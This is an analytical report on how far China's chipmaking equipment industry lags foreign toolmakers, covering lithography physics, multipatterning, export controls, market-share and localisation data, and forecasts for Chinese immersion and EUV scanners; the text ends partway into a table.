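# China's chipmaking equipment: how far behind it is and how foreign tools narrow the gap

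## How chips are made, and what it means to be behind

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment is the machinery that turns discs of silicon into computer chips. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands build most of it. China is the largest buyer, with roughly 40 percent of world demand in 2024, according to TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025). Since 2019 the United States and its allies have limited what factories in China may buy, and American legislators have proposed further limits in a bill called the MATCH Act.

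Arguments about these limits usually start from a claim about how far behind China is, which can refer to its chipmakers or its toolmakers. Chipmakers run chip factories (fabs) and include TSMC of Taiwan and SMIC, the most advanced chipmaker in China. Toolmakers, such as ASML of the Netherlands and Naura of Beijing, build the machines used in those factories. SMIC buys machines from ASML, so a Chinese chipmaker may be much closer to the front of the industry than any Chinese toolmaker is. How much closer depends on what the machines do and how hard each of them is to build.

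### The production cycle

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, often dozens, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The bottom layers hold the transistors, the switches that do the computing, and the upper ones hold the metal wires that connect them. Making a chip often takes more than 1,000 steps (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*), but much of the work is one cycle that the factory repeats layer after layer.

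The cycle starts with deposition, in which a machine coats the wafer with a thin film of the new layer's material, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. Two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, lead in most kinds of deposition. ASM International of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan are strong in atomic layer deposition.

Lithography then draws the circuit pattern. A coating machine, usually from Tokyo Electron, spreads a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist over the film. A scanner shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern, to project the pattern onto the wafer. The resist becomes soluble where the light hits it, and a developing chemical washes those areas away. ASML dominates the market for scanners, and two Japanese firms, Nikon and Canon, share most of the rest.

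Next, an etching machine cuts into the film wherever the resist is gone. At advanced nodes, factories mostly etch with reactive gases, which can cut straight down, whereas a liquid would also cut sideways. Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials lead in etching. Cleaning machines, many of them from Screen of Japan, then remove the leftover resist and debris. On some layers, the factory instead shoots atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts in chosen spots, a step called ion implantation. Applied Materials and Axcelis, both American, are the main suppliers of implanters.

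To finish the layer, a machine polishes it flat so that the next one can be built on a level surface. This step is called chemical mechanical planarization (CMP). Applied Materials leads in this equipment too, followed by Ebara of Japan.

Throughout this process, chipmakers use inspection machines to find defects and check widths, film thickness and alignment. The American firm KLA is the most prominent maker of these machines, which Khan and colleagues rank among the most essential and valuable after lithography equipment. Once the last layer is complete, the wafer goes on to cutting, testing and packaging, where barriers to entry are lower.

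*Solid CSUB Rebound* (TechInsights, 2025) lists ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA as the five largest toolmakers and reports that Chinese newcomers are gaining market share. But a factory needs every step in the cycle, and one missing type of machine is enough to stop a production line, so a country that builds good etching machines but no usable scanner still has to import scanners.

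### Dry DUV, immersion DUV and EUV

Lithography matters most in judging who is behind, because it limits how small a pattern a factory can print. The industry names each generation of chips, or node, by a size in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), and smaller sizes are newer. The size is only a label. How finely the scanner must print depends on pitch, the distance from one wire to the same point on the next. TSMC's tightest metal pitch is 64 nm at its 16 nm node, 40 nm at 7 nm and 28 nm at 5 nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*.

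The finest line that a scanner can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the narrowest line, which in a dense row of equal lines and gaps is half the pitch. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how much light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process, and for a single exposure it cannot physically go below 0.25. Engineers can lower k₁ towards that limit, but to print still narrower lines they need light of a shorter wavelength or optics with a larger numerical aperture.

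Dry deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners have air between the lens and the wafer and use light of 248 nm or, in the better machines, 193 nm. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air. Immersion DUV scanners also use 193 nm light but fill the gap with a thin layer of water, which bends light more strongly than air and raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. ASML and Nikon are the only established makers of immersion scanners, which are the most advanced kind of lithography machine that China can still buy.

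Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth that of DUV. Air and glass absorb this light, so EUV scanners need a completely different design, in which the light travels through a vacuum and bounces off mirrors. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of tin 50,000 times a second. TrendForce puts the price of an EUV scanner at $100 million to $300 million, compared with $20 million to $50 million for a DUV scanner. Only ASML sells EUV scanners, and it has never shipped one to China.

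Putting these values into the formula gives the finest pattern that each type could print in one exposure if k₁ sat exactly at its floor:

| Scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Narrowest line | Tightest pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV, older light source | 248 nm | 0.93 | 67 nm | 133 nm |
| Dry DUV, newer light source | 193 nm | 0.93 | 52 nm | 104 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 71 nm |
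| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 20 nm |

Real factories do somewhat worse. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* gives immersion lithography a practical limit of 40 nm for the line, or 80 nm for the pitch. That is enough for the 28 nm node, where the tightest wire pitch is about 90 nm. TSMC's 7 nm node has a pitch of 40 nm, half the practical limit.

### How multipatterning reaches 7 nm

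Multipatterning gets around the limit by building one layer out of coarser patterns. Printing a row of wires at that 40 nm pitch all at once on an immersion scanner would need a k₁ of 0.14, which is impossible. Printing every second wire doubles the pitch to 80 nm and raises k₁ to 0.28, which is hard but possible. So in a process called litho-etch-litho-etch, the factory prints and etches half the wires, coats the wafer with fresh resist, and uses another mask to print and etch the other half in the gaps.

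A cleverer method needs only one exposure to make the lines. SMIC uses it in N+3, the process behind Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, which TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified as a further shrunken version of SMIC's 7 nm technology. The transistors in that chip stand on silicon ridges, called fins, about 32 nm apart. Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a SemiAnalysis teardown, gives the starting pitch as 128 nm, and the rest works like this:

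1. The scanner prints lines 128 nm apart. This needs a k₁ of about 0.45, which is comfortable.
2. A deposition machine coats the lines with a thin film, and an etching machine removes the film from every flat surface, so that it survives only on the side walls of the lines.
3. The factory removes the original lines. Each has left two thin walls behind, and the walls stand 64 nm apart.
4. A second round of coating and etching, with the walls now serving as the lines, brings the spacing down to 32 nm.

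Self-aligned quadruple patterning halves the pitch twice. SMIC needs it for the tightest wires in N+3, which have a pitch of 32.5 nm. With one halving, the scanner would have to print at a pitch of 65 nm, below the 71 nm minimum in the table. With two, it prints at 130 nm.

Huxiu puts the density of SMIC's N+3 process at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a refined version of its 7 nm process. N+3's wire pitch is also tighter than the 36 nm of Intel's much newer 18A process, but *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) calls that comparison cherry-picked. Intel chose a looser pitch because it had moved the power wiring to the back of the chip. SMIC makes N+3 with immersion scanners and multipatterning, the same method TSMC used when it first reached 7 nm.

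Side-wall patterning first of all requires more exposures. It produces only parallel stripes, and a circuit needs stripes of different lengths, so the factory has to cut them using additional masks and exposures. Michael Lercel of ASML said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV* that anything other than a plain grating takes more exposures than the theoretical number. Before anyone had mass-produced 7 nm chips, ASML counted 34 lithography steps for that node with immersion alone and 9 with EUV alone. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, an article from the same period, gives a lower ratio, up to twice as many exposures in total. The two figures probably measure different things, since a whole chip includes many coarse layers that need one exposure either way, but ASML also had a commercial interest in promoting EUV.

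Each additional exposure takes up scanner time, so the same scanners turn out fewer wafers. It also requires more coating, etching and measuring, which occupies other machines. However, SemiAnalysis estimated that doubling the cost of lithography at a 14 nm node would raise the cost of a wafer by only about 19 percent, which a subsidised chipmaker can bear.

Aligning the exposures is a harder problem than paying for them. Overlay is the accuracy with which a scanner places one pattern relative to an earlier one, and ASML's best immersion scanner of 2022 achieved 1.5 nm. In the earlier example of a 40 nm pitch, the wires and gaps are each 20 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 1.5 nm off, the gaps alternate between 18.5 and 21.5 nm, and the chip will probably still work. If it lands 5 nm off, they alternate between 15 and 25 nm, and neighbouring wires come dangerously close to touching.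 A scanner with the right wavelength and lens is therefore still no use for multipatterning if its overlay is poor. Mixing scanners from different makers adds more error because their calibrations differ, as TrendForce points out, and this puts any new maker at a disadvantage.

SemiAnalysis writes that quadruple patterning means aligning four layers of lithography, which is true when the factory uses repeated exposures. In the self-aligned version, the process itself positions the walls, so overlay is a problem only when the factory makes the cuts. But if the original lines are slightly too wide, or the film slightly too thick, wide and narrow gaps alternate across the whole pattern.

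All these errors reduce yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose, for illustration, that every lithography step ruins 0.5 percent of the chips. Nine steps would leave 96 percent of them intact, and 34 steps would leave 84 percent. Actual losses are less regular, and SMIC does not publish its yields, but outside evidence is consistent with this pattern. Huxiu describes wire trenches in N+3 with visibly sloping walls, a sign that quadruple patterning leaves little margin for error. The policy journal American Affairs reports that SMIC is pushing ASML's machines past their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields.

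### Two lags that can differ by a decade

The chipmakers' lag is the number of years between when the leading chipmakers first produce a node in volume and when China's do. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018, and SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022, a lag of about four years, or somewhat more if those early shipments were too small to count as volume production. At 5 nm the lag is longer and still growing. TSMC was making a 5 nm chip for Huawei, the Kirin 9000, in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. SMIC's N+3 process reached the market five years later and is still "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*.

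The toolmakers' lag is the number of years between a leading foreign machine entering production and a comparable Chinese machine doing so. For immersion scanners, which SMIC needs for all of these chips, it is about twenty years. ChinaTechNews's *Mid-2030s at the earliest* (2026) says ASML has effectively owned that market for two decades. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the first five scanners from a Chinese programme reached factories only in 2026 and were being validated at 28 nm at the end of July. Some of their critical parts still come from Japan, according to TrendForce (2026). SMIC was about four years behind TSMC at 7 nm, while Chinese scanner makers were some twenty years behind ASML, because SMIC imported ASML's scanners from the Netherlands.

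The pattern was the same in 2021, when Khan and colleagues surveyed the industry. SMIC was making small quantities of 14 nm chips, and TSMC had reached 5 nm. China's best scanner was a dry 193 nm machine from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), meant for the 90 nm node, and even Chinese factories weren't using it for mass production. ASML had launched its first 193 nm scanner in 1998.

The toolmakers' lag differs greatly depending on whether it is measured to a prototype or, as here, to entry into production. A machine that prints a good pattern once may still be too slow or too erratic for a factory, and fixing this takes years of testing and feedback from buyers, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. SMEE planned to introduce a 28 nm immersion scanner by 2021 or 2022, and an estimate of the lag based on that announcement would have been wrong by at least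 four years.

The definition is imprecise about what counts as "comparable." An immersion scanner may match ASML's early models on resolution but trail its 2022 model badly on overlay, so the measured lag depends on which ASML machine is used for comparison. The toolmakers' lag also differs by type of machine, and is much shorter in etching than in lithography. By 2021, TSMC was using etching machines from AMEC, a Shanghai firm, on its 7 and 5 nm lines, though not for the finest features.

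Public statements often fail to distinguish the chipmakers' lag from the toolmakers' lag. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has put China 10 to 15 years behind "in chip manufacturing". That overstates SMIC's lag at 7 nm but understates the lag in Chinese immersion scanners, if it is counted from ASML's first immersion scanner. Chinese chipmakers are less far behind than Chinese toolmakers because they can use imported machines. If they could buy nothing abroad and their installed machines wore out, their lag would gradually approach the toolmakers' lag, and the type of machine that China builds worst would limit them most.

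### Export controls from 2019 to 2024

Chinese factories need export licences to keep importing foreign tools. These are government permissions to ship particular goods to particular buyers. By the end of 2024, five sets of measures had changed the terms. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the background to the first three.

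- July 2019, the EUV licence: at Washington's urging, the Dutch government blocked ASML's licence to export an EUV scanner to SMIC.
- December 2020, SMIC's listing: the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive US goods. The listing bars SMIC from buying equipment "uniquely required" for nodes of 10 nm and below.
- October 2022, the US rules: the United States moved from named companies to China as a whole. Suppliers need a licence to send US equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which for processors means roughly 16 nm and below, with separate thresholds for memory. US citizens and residents need one to support such factories. The rules also cover US parts for Chinese toolmakers.
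- July and September 2023, the Japanese and Dutch rules: Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment, among them machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion scanners, from the model NXT:2000i onwards, and for some deposition machines. Older immersion models stayed outside the Dutch rule of that year.
- December 2024, the US additions: the Commerce Department added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to its controls, along with some software and the fast memory that AI chips use. It extended the equipment controls to certain machines made abroad with US technology, but exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. It also put 140 more entities on the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers, including Hwatsing, which CSET credits with almost all of China's recent gains in polishing machines.

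## How far behind Chinese toolmakers are, by type of machine

In 2025 Chinese toolmakers earned 12.6 percent of world revenue in polishing machines, 10.2 percent in etching and cleaning, 9.8 percent in deposition and 0.2 percent in lithography, according to *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, an analysis for CSET (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026).

According to CSET's earlier analysis, China's share of etching and cleaning rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to almost 9 percent in 2024, and its share of deposition rose from 2 to 7 percent. Its share of polishing rose eight percentage points over the same period, largely because it jumped from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023. Its share of lithography barely changed. In 2025 the largest gain was in ion implanters, where China's share rose 2.8 percentage points after falling over the previous five years.

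A handful of companies account for most of this growth. Naura and AMEC each had about 5 percent of the world market for dry etching (etching with gases) in 2024. Naura also makes deposition machines, and TrendForce ranks it fifth among the world's toolmakers by 2025 sales, up from eighth in 2022. That put it ahead of KLA, which specialises in inspection, but the ranking reflects Naura's size and range more than any lead in inspection, where Chinese firms are still weak.

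### Weak spots in the strong categories

Some deposition machines are much harder to make than others. Chinese firms are the largest suppliers of deposition machines for products other than integrated circuits. In physical vapour deposition, which is common for metal films, Naura's share of the world market rose from 1 percent in 2019 to 10 percent in 2024. In chemical vapour deposition, China had 7 percent of the market and the United States had 78 percent. But in atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, China had less than 1 percent in 2024 and had gained no share in five years.

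CSET considers atomic layer deposition critical at the most advanced nodes. The technique also suits the side-wall patterning that SMIC uses, which needs a film of even thickness to space the whole pattern correctly. A Chinese factory could therefore buy most of its deposition machines from domestic suppliers and still have to import the ones it needs for its best chips.

In etching, China's high share is in a small market. China and Japan tied for first place in dry stripping machines, which remove leftover photoresist, with 35 percent each. That market was worth about $300 million in 2024. China's share was roughly $105 million, and much of it belonged to Mattson, an American company that has been under Chinese ownership since 2016. In the $18.5 billion market for dry etching machines, China had 11 percent, or about $2 billion, while American firms had 59 percent and Japanese firms had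 29 percent.

CSET warns that market share is a "lagging indicator of innovation" and advises against using it to judge specific capabilities. A toolmaker earns little from a new machine until a chipmaker has qualified it, which can take years. SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion scanner in 2025, for example, but China's share of lithography was still 0.2 percent. Market share can also overstate a toolmaker's abilities, because a dollar of sales to a factory making 28 nm car chips counts as much as a dollar of sales to a 7 nm line. CSET's data leave out machines that a conglomerate builds only for itself.

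For most types of machine, the best available guide to capability is the most advanced node at which a factory can use the machine. AMEC says its etching machines work at 5 nm. But Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* describes Chinese machines for etching, deposition, cleaning, polishing and resist coating as strong mainly at 28 nm and older nodes. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) reports that the leading Chinese firms have early machines that can handle 7 nm, and says the main obstacle to qualifying them is the lack of close feedback between toolmakers and factories.

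Resist coating is a less obvious weakness. The machines that apply and develop the photoresist must match the scanner mechanically and thermally, and Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the market for them in 2022. Its Chinese competitor, Kingsemi, has reached 28 nm and is working towards 14 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026).

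### Why localisation rates disagree

A localisation rate is the Chinese toolmakers' share of the equipment that factories in China buy. It should be higher than their share of the world market, because they presumably sell mostly at home. China bought about 37 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to industry figures in 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速* (2026). If Chinese toolmakers had sold nothing abroad, and China's share of purchases were the same for every type of machine, world market shares of 9.8 to 12.6 percent would mean localisation rates of about 26 to 34 percent.

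The market research firm Yole Group gives similar estimates. Its *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* puts localisation in 2025 at over 30 percent for deposition, for etching and cleaning, and for polishing. It gives about 12 percent for ion implantation, resist processing and inspection, and less than 5 percent for lithography.

China's semiconductor industry association has published much higher rates. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives the association's 2025 figures as 35 percent for all equipment, over 40 percent for etching and deposition, 25 percent for inspection and 18 percent for lithography.

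| Type of machine | World revenue share (Dohmen and Feldgoise) | Localisation rate (Yole Group) | Localisation rate (industry association) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 12.6% | over 30% | – |
| Etching and cleaning | 10.2% | over 30% | over 40% (etching) |
| Deposition | 9.8% | over 30% | over 40% |
| Inspection | – | about 12% | 25% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | under 5% | 18% |
| All equipment | – | – | 35% |

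Most of the disagreement over the total probably comes from counting machines in one case and money in the other. The clearest evidence is a Korean newspaper article, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), which gives two rates for 2025, both from the Chinese research firm JW Insights. Chinese toolmakers received 23 percent of what Chinese companies spent on new equipment, but they built 35 percent of the machines installed. The research firm MIR, whose data 芯智讯 also reports, measures spending too and puts the share at 21 percent for machines that process wafers, up from 10 percent in 2021. The association's 35 percent is probably the same as JW Insights' count of machines, although Tom's Hardware describes it as a share of purchases and CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes it as a share of the market, which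 both suggest money. CSIS also has the rate rising from 25 to 35 percent in one year, exactly as JW Insights' count does.

If Chinese machines make up 35 percent of the total number but only 23 percent of the spending, the average Chinese machine costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Chinese toolmakers may charge less for similar machines, but they also sell hardly any of the most expensive ones.

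The 35 percent is probably the Chinese share of machines installed during 2025, which is how Wang (2026) describes it in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. The Korean article treats it as the share of all machines in Chinese factories, which is hardly plausible. If the factories added a fifth to their stock of machines in 2025, 85 percent of the new machines would have had to be Chinese to raise the Chinese share of the whole stock from 25 to 35 percent. If those machines accounted for only 23 percent of spending, each would have sold for about a twentieth of the price of a foreign machine. If 35 percent is instead the share of new installations, the Chinese share of the installed base must be lower. AMEC has estimated it at 15 to 30 percent.

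The three figures for lithography differ by a factor of 90. CSET's 0.2 percent is Chinese toolmakers' share of world revenue from machines that print patterns on wafers in chip factories. China accounted for about a third of ASML's sales in 2025, so if its share of all lithography purchases was similar, Chinese toolmakers received about 0.6 percent of what the country's factories spent on these machines. Yole seems to include machines for advanced packaging, which print the much coarser patterns that join finished chips together. CSET counts those machines separately, and Yole writes that Chinese lithography firms concentrate on them. Including them could explain a rate of a few percent.

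The association's 18 percent again looks like a count of machines. TOP创新区研究院's *中国芯片一年卖了2400亿美元，但份额只有6%？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites the same figure and says that most of these machines are low-end models or for packaging. For 18 percent of the machines to account for less than 5 percent of spending, the average Chinese machine would have to cost less than a quarter as much as the average foreign one, which is plausible given that the foreign ones include immersion scanners. However, 芯智讯 reports that the same association called the localisation of lithography extremely low, without giving a number. The 18 percent is therefore the least reliable figure in the table, and it is almost no help in judging whether China can do without ASML.

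Localisation rates can also rise without technical progress. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese chipmakers that add capacity have had to buy at least half of the equipment for it from domestic suppliers since the end of 2025. If a chipmaker complies by choosing a worse domestic machine, the localisation rate rises but Chinese toolmakers remain as far behind as before.

### SMEE's dry scanners

SMEE, the Shanghai company that made China's best scanner of 2021, still sells only dry machines. Two of its current models are the SSB800 and the SSC800. The SSB800 uses 365 nm i-line light, a longer wavelength than any DUV light, and the SSC800 uses 248 nm light from a krypton fluoride (KrF) laser. Scanners that use i-line light print a chip's coarser layers and are the easiest to build. SMEE had 4 percent of the world market for them in 2024, and TrendForce reports that it has begun to displace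 foreign suppliers.

SMEE's most advanced dry scanner is the SSA600, which uses 193 nm light and is meant for the 90 nm node. One Tom's Hardware article says that SMEE built a prototype in 2011 but never reached sustained commercial sales, while another says the machine was in mass production by May 2025. Both could be true if SMEE took more than a decade to get from prototype to mass production.

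A December 2025 government contract is better evidence of what SMEE can deliver. The company agreed to supply a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm for about 110 million yuan ($16 million). That overlay error is ten times that of ASML's best immersion scanner. A KrF scanner prints less demanding layers and does not need to be as accurate as an immersion scanner, but an overlay error of 15 nm would make it useless for multipatterning.

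In November 2026 SMEE showed cutaway models of its SSC800 and SSB800 scanners at a trade fair in Shanghai. It claimed that Chinese suppliers provide over 90 percent of the scanners' key parts, that its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines, and that they are running more than 92 percent of the time. 21世纪经济报道's *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026) reports these claims and adds that the scanners match leading foreign ones in imaging but still trail them in overlay and output. It gives no figures for overlay or output, and the only evidence for any of these claims is the company's word.

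SMEE's many machines took several years to process ten million wafers, about as many as four ASML immersion scanners could process in one year at full speed. Some of ASML's current immersion scanners can process 330 wafers an hour. At that speed, one machine running 92 percent of the time would process about 2.7 million wafers a year, though factories run their scanners more slowly in practice.

SMEE's claim that it sources 90 percent of its parts locally applies to its systems for processing wafers, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The two on show were an i-line and a KrF machine. The claim doesn't extend to immersion scanners, which need far better lenses and a different laser, and the Chinese ones still contain critical parts from Japan. City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON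 China 2026*, an article on another trade fair in March 2026, describes SMEE's lithography technology as "100 percent in-house". The two claims could both be true, because a company can design all of its technology itself and still buy a tenth of its parts abroad, but only the 90 percent figure is specific enough to check.

### The Chinese immersion scanner

SMEE's attempt at an immersion scanner, the SSA/800, has gone badly. In late 2023 one of its shareholders announced that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, then withdrew the statement. Tom's Hardware reports that no factory has ever used the machine.

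The scanner now on trial comes mainly from another company, Yuliangsheng, which started in Shanghai in 2022 and is an affiliate of the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner, code-named Mount Everest, and hoped to use it on a production line from 2027.

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was manufacturing immersion scanners. A Reuters story, published by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), then named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and belongs to two state-owned shareholders.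 It has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Reuters got the name from one anonymous source, but company records give it some support, as they show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address. Aishengna has no website, has published nothing about its work and did not answer Reuters' questions.

The Information's sources expected about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The first buyers are SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. It is unclear whether they had received their machines by the end of July. On 29 July Reuters reported that deliveries were still to come during 2026, but a day later DIGITIMES reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five.

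Both numbers are small for "mass production." ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, so five machines would equal less than 4 percent of its output. ASML plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30 percent in 2027. If its shipments grow at the same rate, 20 Chinese machines would equal about 12 percent of its output that year.

The machine's capabilities are much less certain than its existence. According to press reports, it prints features for 28 nm chips in one exposure and can reach 7 nm with multipatterning. Nobody has shown the machine in public, and neither Aishengna nor Yuliangsheng has confirmed the reports. The 28 nm claim is plausible because immersion scanners elsewhere have done this for many years, and the first Chinese ones are in factories. The 7 nm claim depends on the machine's overlay, which nobody has disclosed, so outsiders cannot judge whether it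 would make working 7 nm chips.

Throughput is undisclosed too, and it matters just as much for estimates of capacity. Twenty scanners running at half the speed of ASML's would do the work of only ten of ASML's, and less if they broke down more often. Reuters' source said the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase wrote that high-volume manufacturing depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. The delivery of a handful of machines does not show that they meet any of these requirements.

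### Five years, fifteen or twenty

The best-known estimates of China's lag measure different things. The lowest comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* puts China about five years behind in high-volume manufacturing of the most advanced logic chips, such as processors. That figure compares SMIC with TSMC, so it measures the lag of China's chipmakers, not its toolmakers. ITIF says separately that the toolmakers are even further behind, and cites one commentator's guess of as many as five generations.

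The estimate of 10 to 15 years by Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, also concerns chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* reports that he told the Dutch newspaper NRC that China will lag the West by that much because of the ban on EUV exports. His estimate therefore fits the nodes at which EUV becomes important better than it fits 7 nm, which SMIC reached without EUV.

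The 20-year figure often quoted for China's lag in lithography comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. According to *Goldman Sachs*, Wccftech's article on the bank's research note, ASML needed 20 years and $40 billion to get from 65 nm lithography to below 3 nm, and Goldman expected Chinese toolmakers to need at least as long to match ASML's current machines. The figure is a forecast of how long catching up will take. It equals the current lag only if Chinese firms are starting from where ASML was 20 years ago, and it will prove right only if they advance no faster than ASML did, even though they can study machines that already exist. In its headline, Wccftech applied the figure to China's whole advanced chip industry.

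Tom's Hardware finds the 20-year estimate reasonable for a different reason. The best scanner on SMEE's website was the SSA600, which resembles machines that ASML sold in the early 2000s. This comparison does measure the lag between toolmakers, but only for dry scanners. Tom's Hardware settled on a lower estimate for SMEE because both SMEE and SiCarrier had worked on 28 nm immersion machines. It put SMEE more than 10 years behind ASML's NXT:2000i, an advanced immersion scanner, and well over 15 years behind ASML's EUV machines.

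Two newer estimates are also forecasts. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that China would have its own advanced lithography by 2030. Less than two weeks earlier, Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's mirrors, had said China would need about 15 years. TOP创新区研究院 points out that Zeiss was talking about EUV, while Huang didn't specify the type of machine. It adds that Huang and Zeiss both oppose export controls and have businesses to protect.

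Chinese toolmakers appear to be 15 to 19 years behind in immersion scanners, depending on which dates are compared. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i, which Tom's Hardware dates to 2008 and other sources to 2009. Tom's Hardware also says ASML's 28 nm immersion technology was mature in 2010, which could serve as the starting point instead. SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's scanner by September 2025 and hopes to use it in production from 2027.

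| Chinese milestone | Counted from 2008 | Counted from 2009 | Counted from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at SMIC, 2025 | 17 years | 16 years | 15 years |
| First production use, 2027 at the earliest | 19 years | 18 years | 17 years |

The toolmakers' lag is measured from production to production, so the second row is the right one to use. In that row, the lag is 17 to 19 years, or more if SMIC misses its target. Tom's Hardware counts from 2008 and describes the design as roughly a decade and a half behind what ASML sells today, but by 2026 the gap was 18 years. The figure of about 20 years for immersion scanners is a little higher because it counts from ASML's early years in that market, before the NXT:1950i.

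These figures all depend on the NXT:1950i being the right match, and the lag is longer if the Chinese scanner's overlay or throughput turns out to be worse. The same uncertainty affects forecasts. One method in AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* matches the Chinese machine to an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML took to improve on it.

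## Forecasts for Chinese immersion and EUV lithography

AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, published this method in June 2026 together with a publication called The Substrate. It expects Chinese immersion scanners to make 7 nm chips on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s, and Chinese EUV scanners to make 5 nm chips on that scale towards 2040. Others have given dates as early as 2028, but many of those dates are for easier milestones.

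A new scanner goes through several stages before it affects the supply of chips, and a forecast of its arrival could refer to any of them. A prototype shows that the design can work. A first delivery puts a machine in a chipmaker's factory, where months or years of testing begin. Commercial-scale use starts when chipmakers rely on a fleet of the machines to make chips for sale. These stages can be many years apart. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, had a full prototype in 2010, and began shipping a high-volume model in 2017. Samsung and TSMC started commercial production with it at 7 nm in 2019, and TSMC reached 5 nm in 2020.

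AI Futures Project forecasts only the last stage, large-scale commercial use. Its forecasts cover Chinese immersion scanners that can make 7 nm chips and Chinese EUV scanners that can make chips at 5 nm and below.

### Counting from ASML's history

AI Futures Project uses two methods for its forecast. In the industry-level method, it measures how long the world's chip industry took to bring a technology from early development to commercial production, then adds that time to the year China started.

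The forecast range for Chinese immersion lithography is 2032 to 2038, based on how long foreign companies took. The earlier date uses the 30 years from 1988, when Nikon delivered the first DUV machine to factories for research, to 2018, when TSMC began making 7 nm chips with immersion scanners. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The later date uses the time from first product to commercial production. ASML shipped its first 248 nm scanner in 1991, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm chips. SMEE sold its first in 2011, and adding 27 years gives 2038.

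EUV took the world 23 years, from the founding of the industry consortium EUV LLC in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. China's start could be dated to 2015, when the industrial plan Made in China 2025 set EUV as a goal, or to 2021, when Huawei turned to building up Chinese toolmakers after losing access to TSMC.

The product-level method skips the early history. AI Futures Project judged that the immersion scanner SMIC was testing in 2025 resembled ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to ship the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips and which China has imported in large numbers. TSMC began 7 nm production three years after that. China's 2025 EUV prototype generates EUV light, but it had not made working chips and relies mainly on foreign parts. AI Futures Project therefore matched it to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 rather than its full prototype of 2010.

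| Milestone | Method | Time taken elsewhere | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
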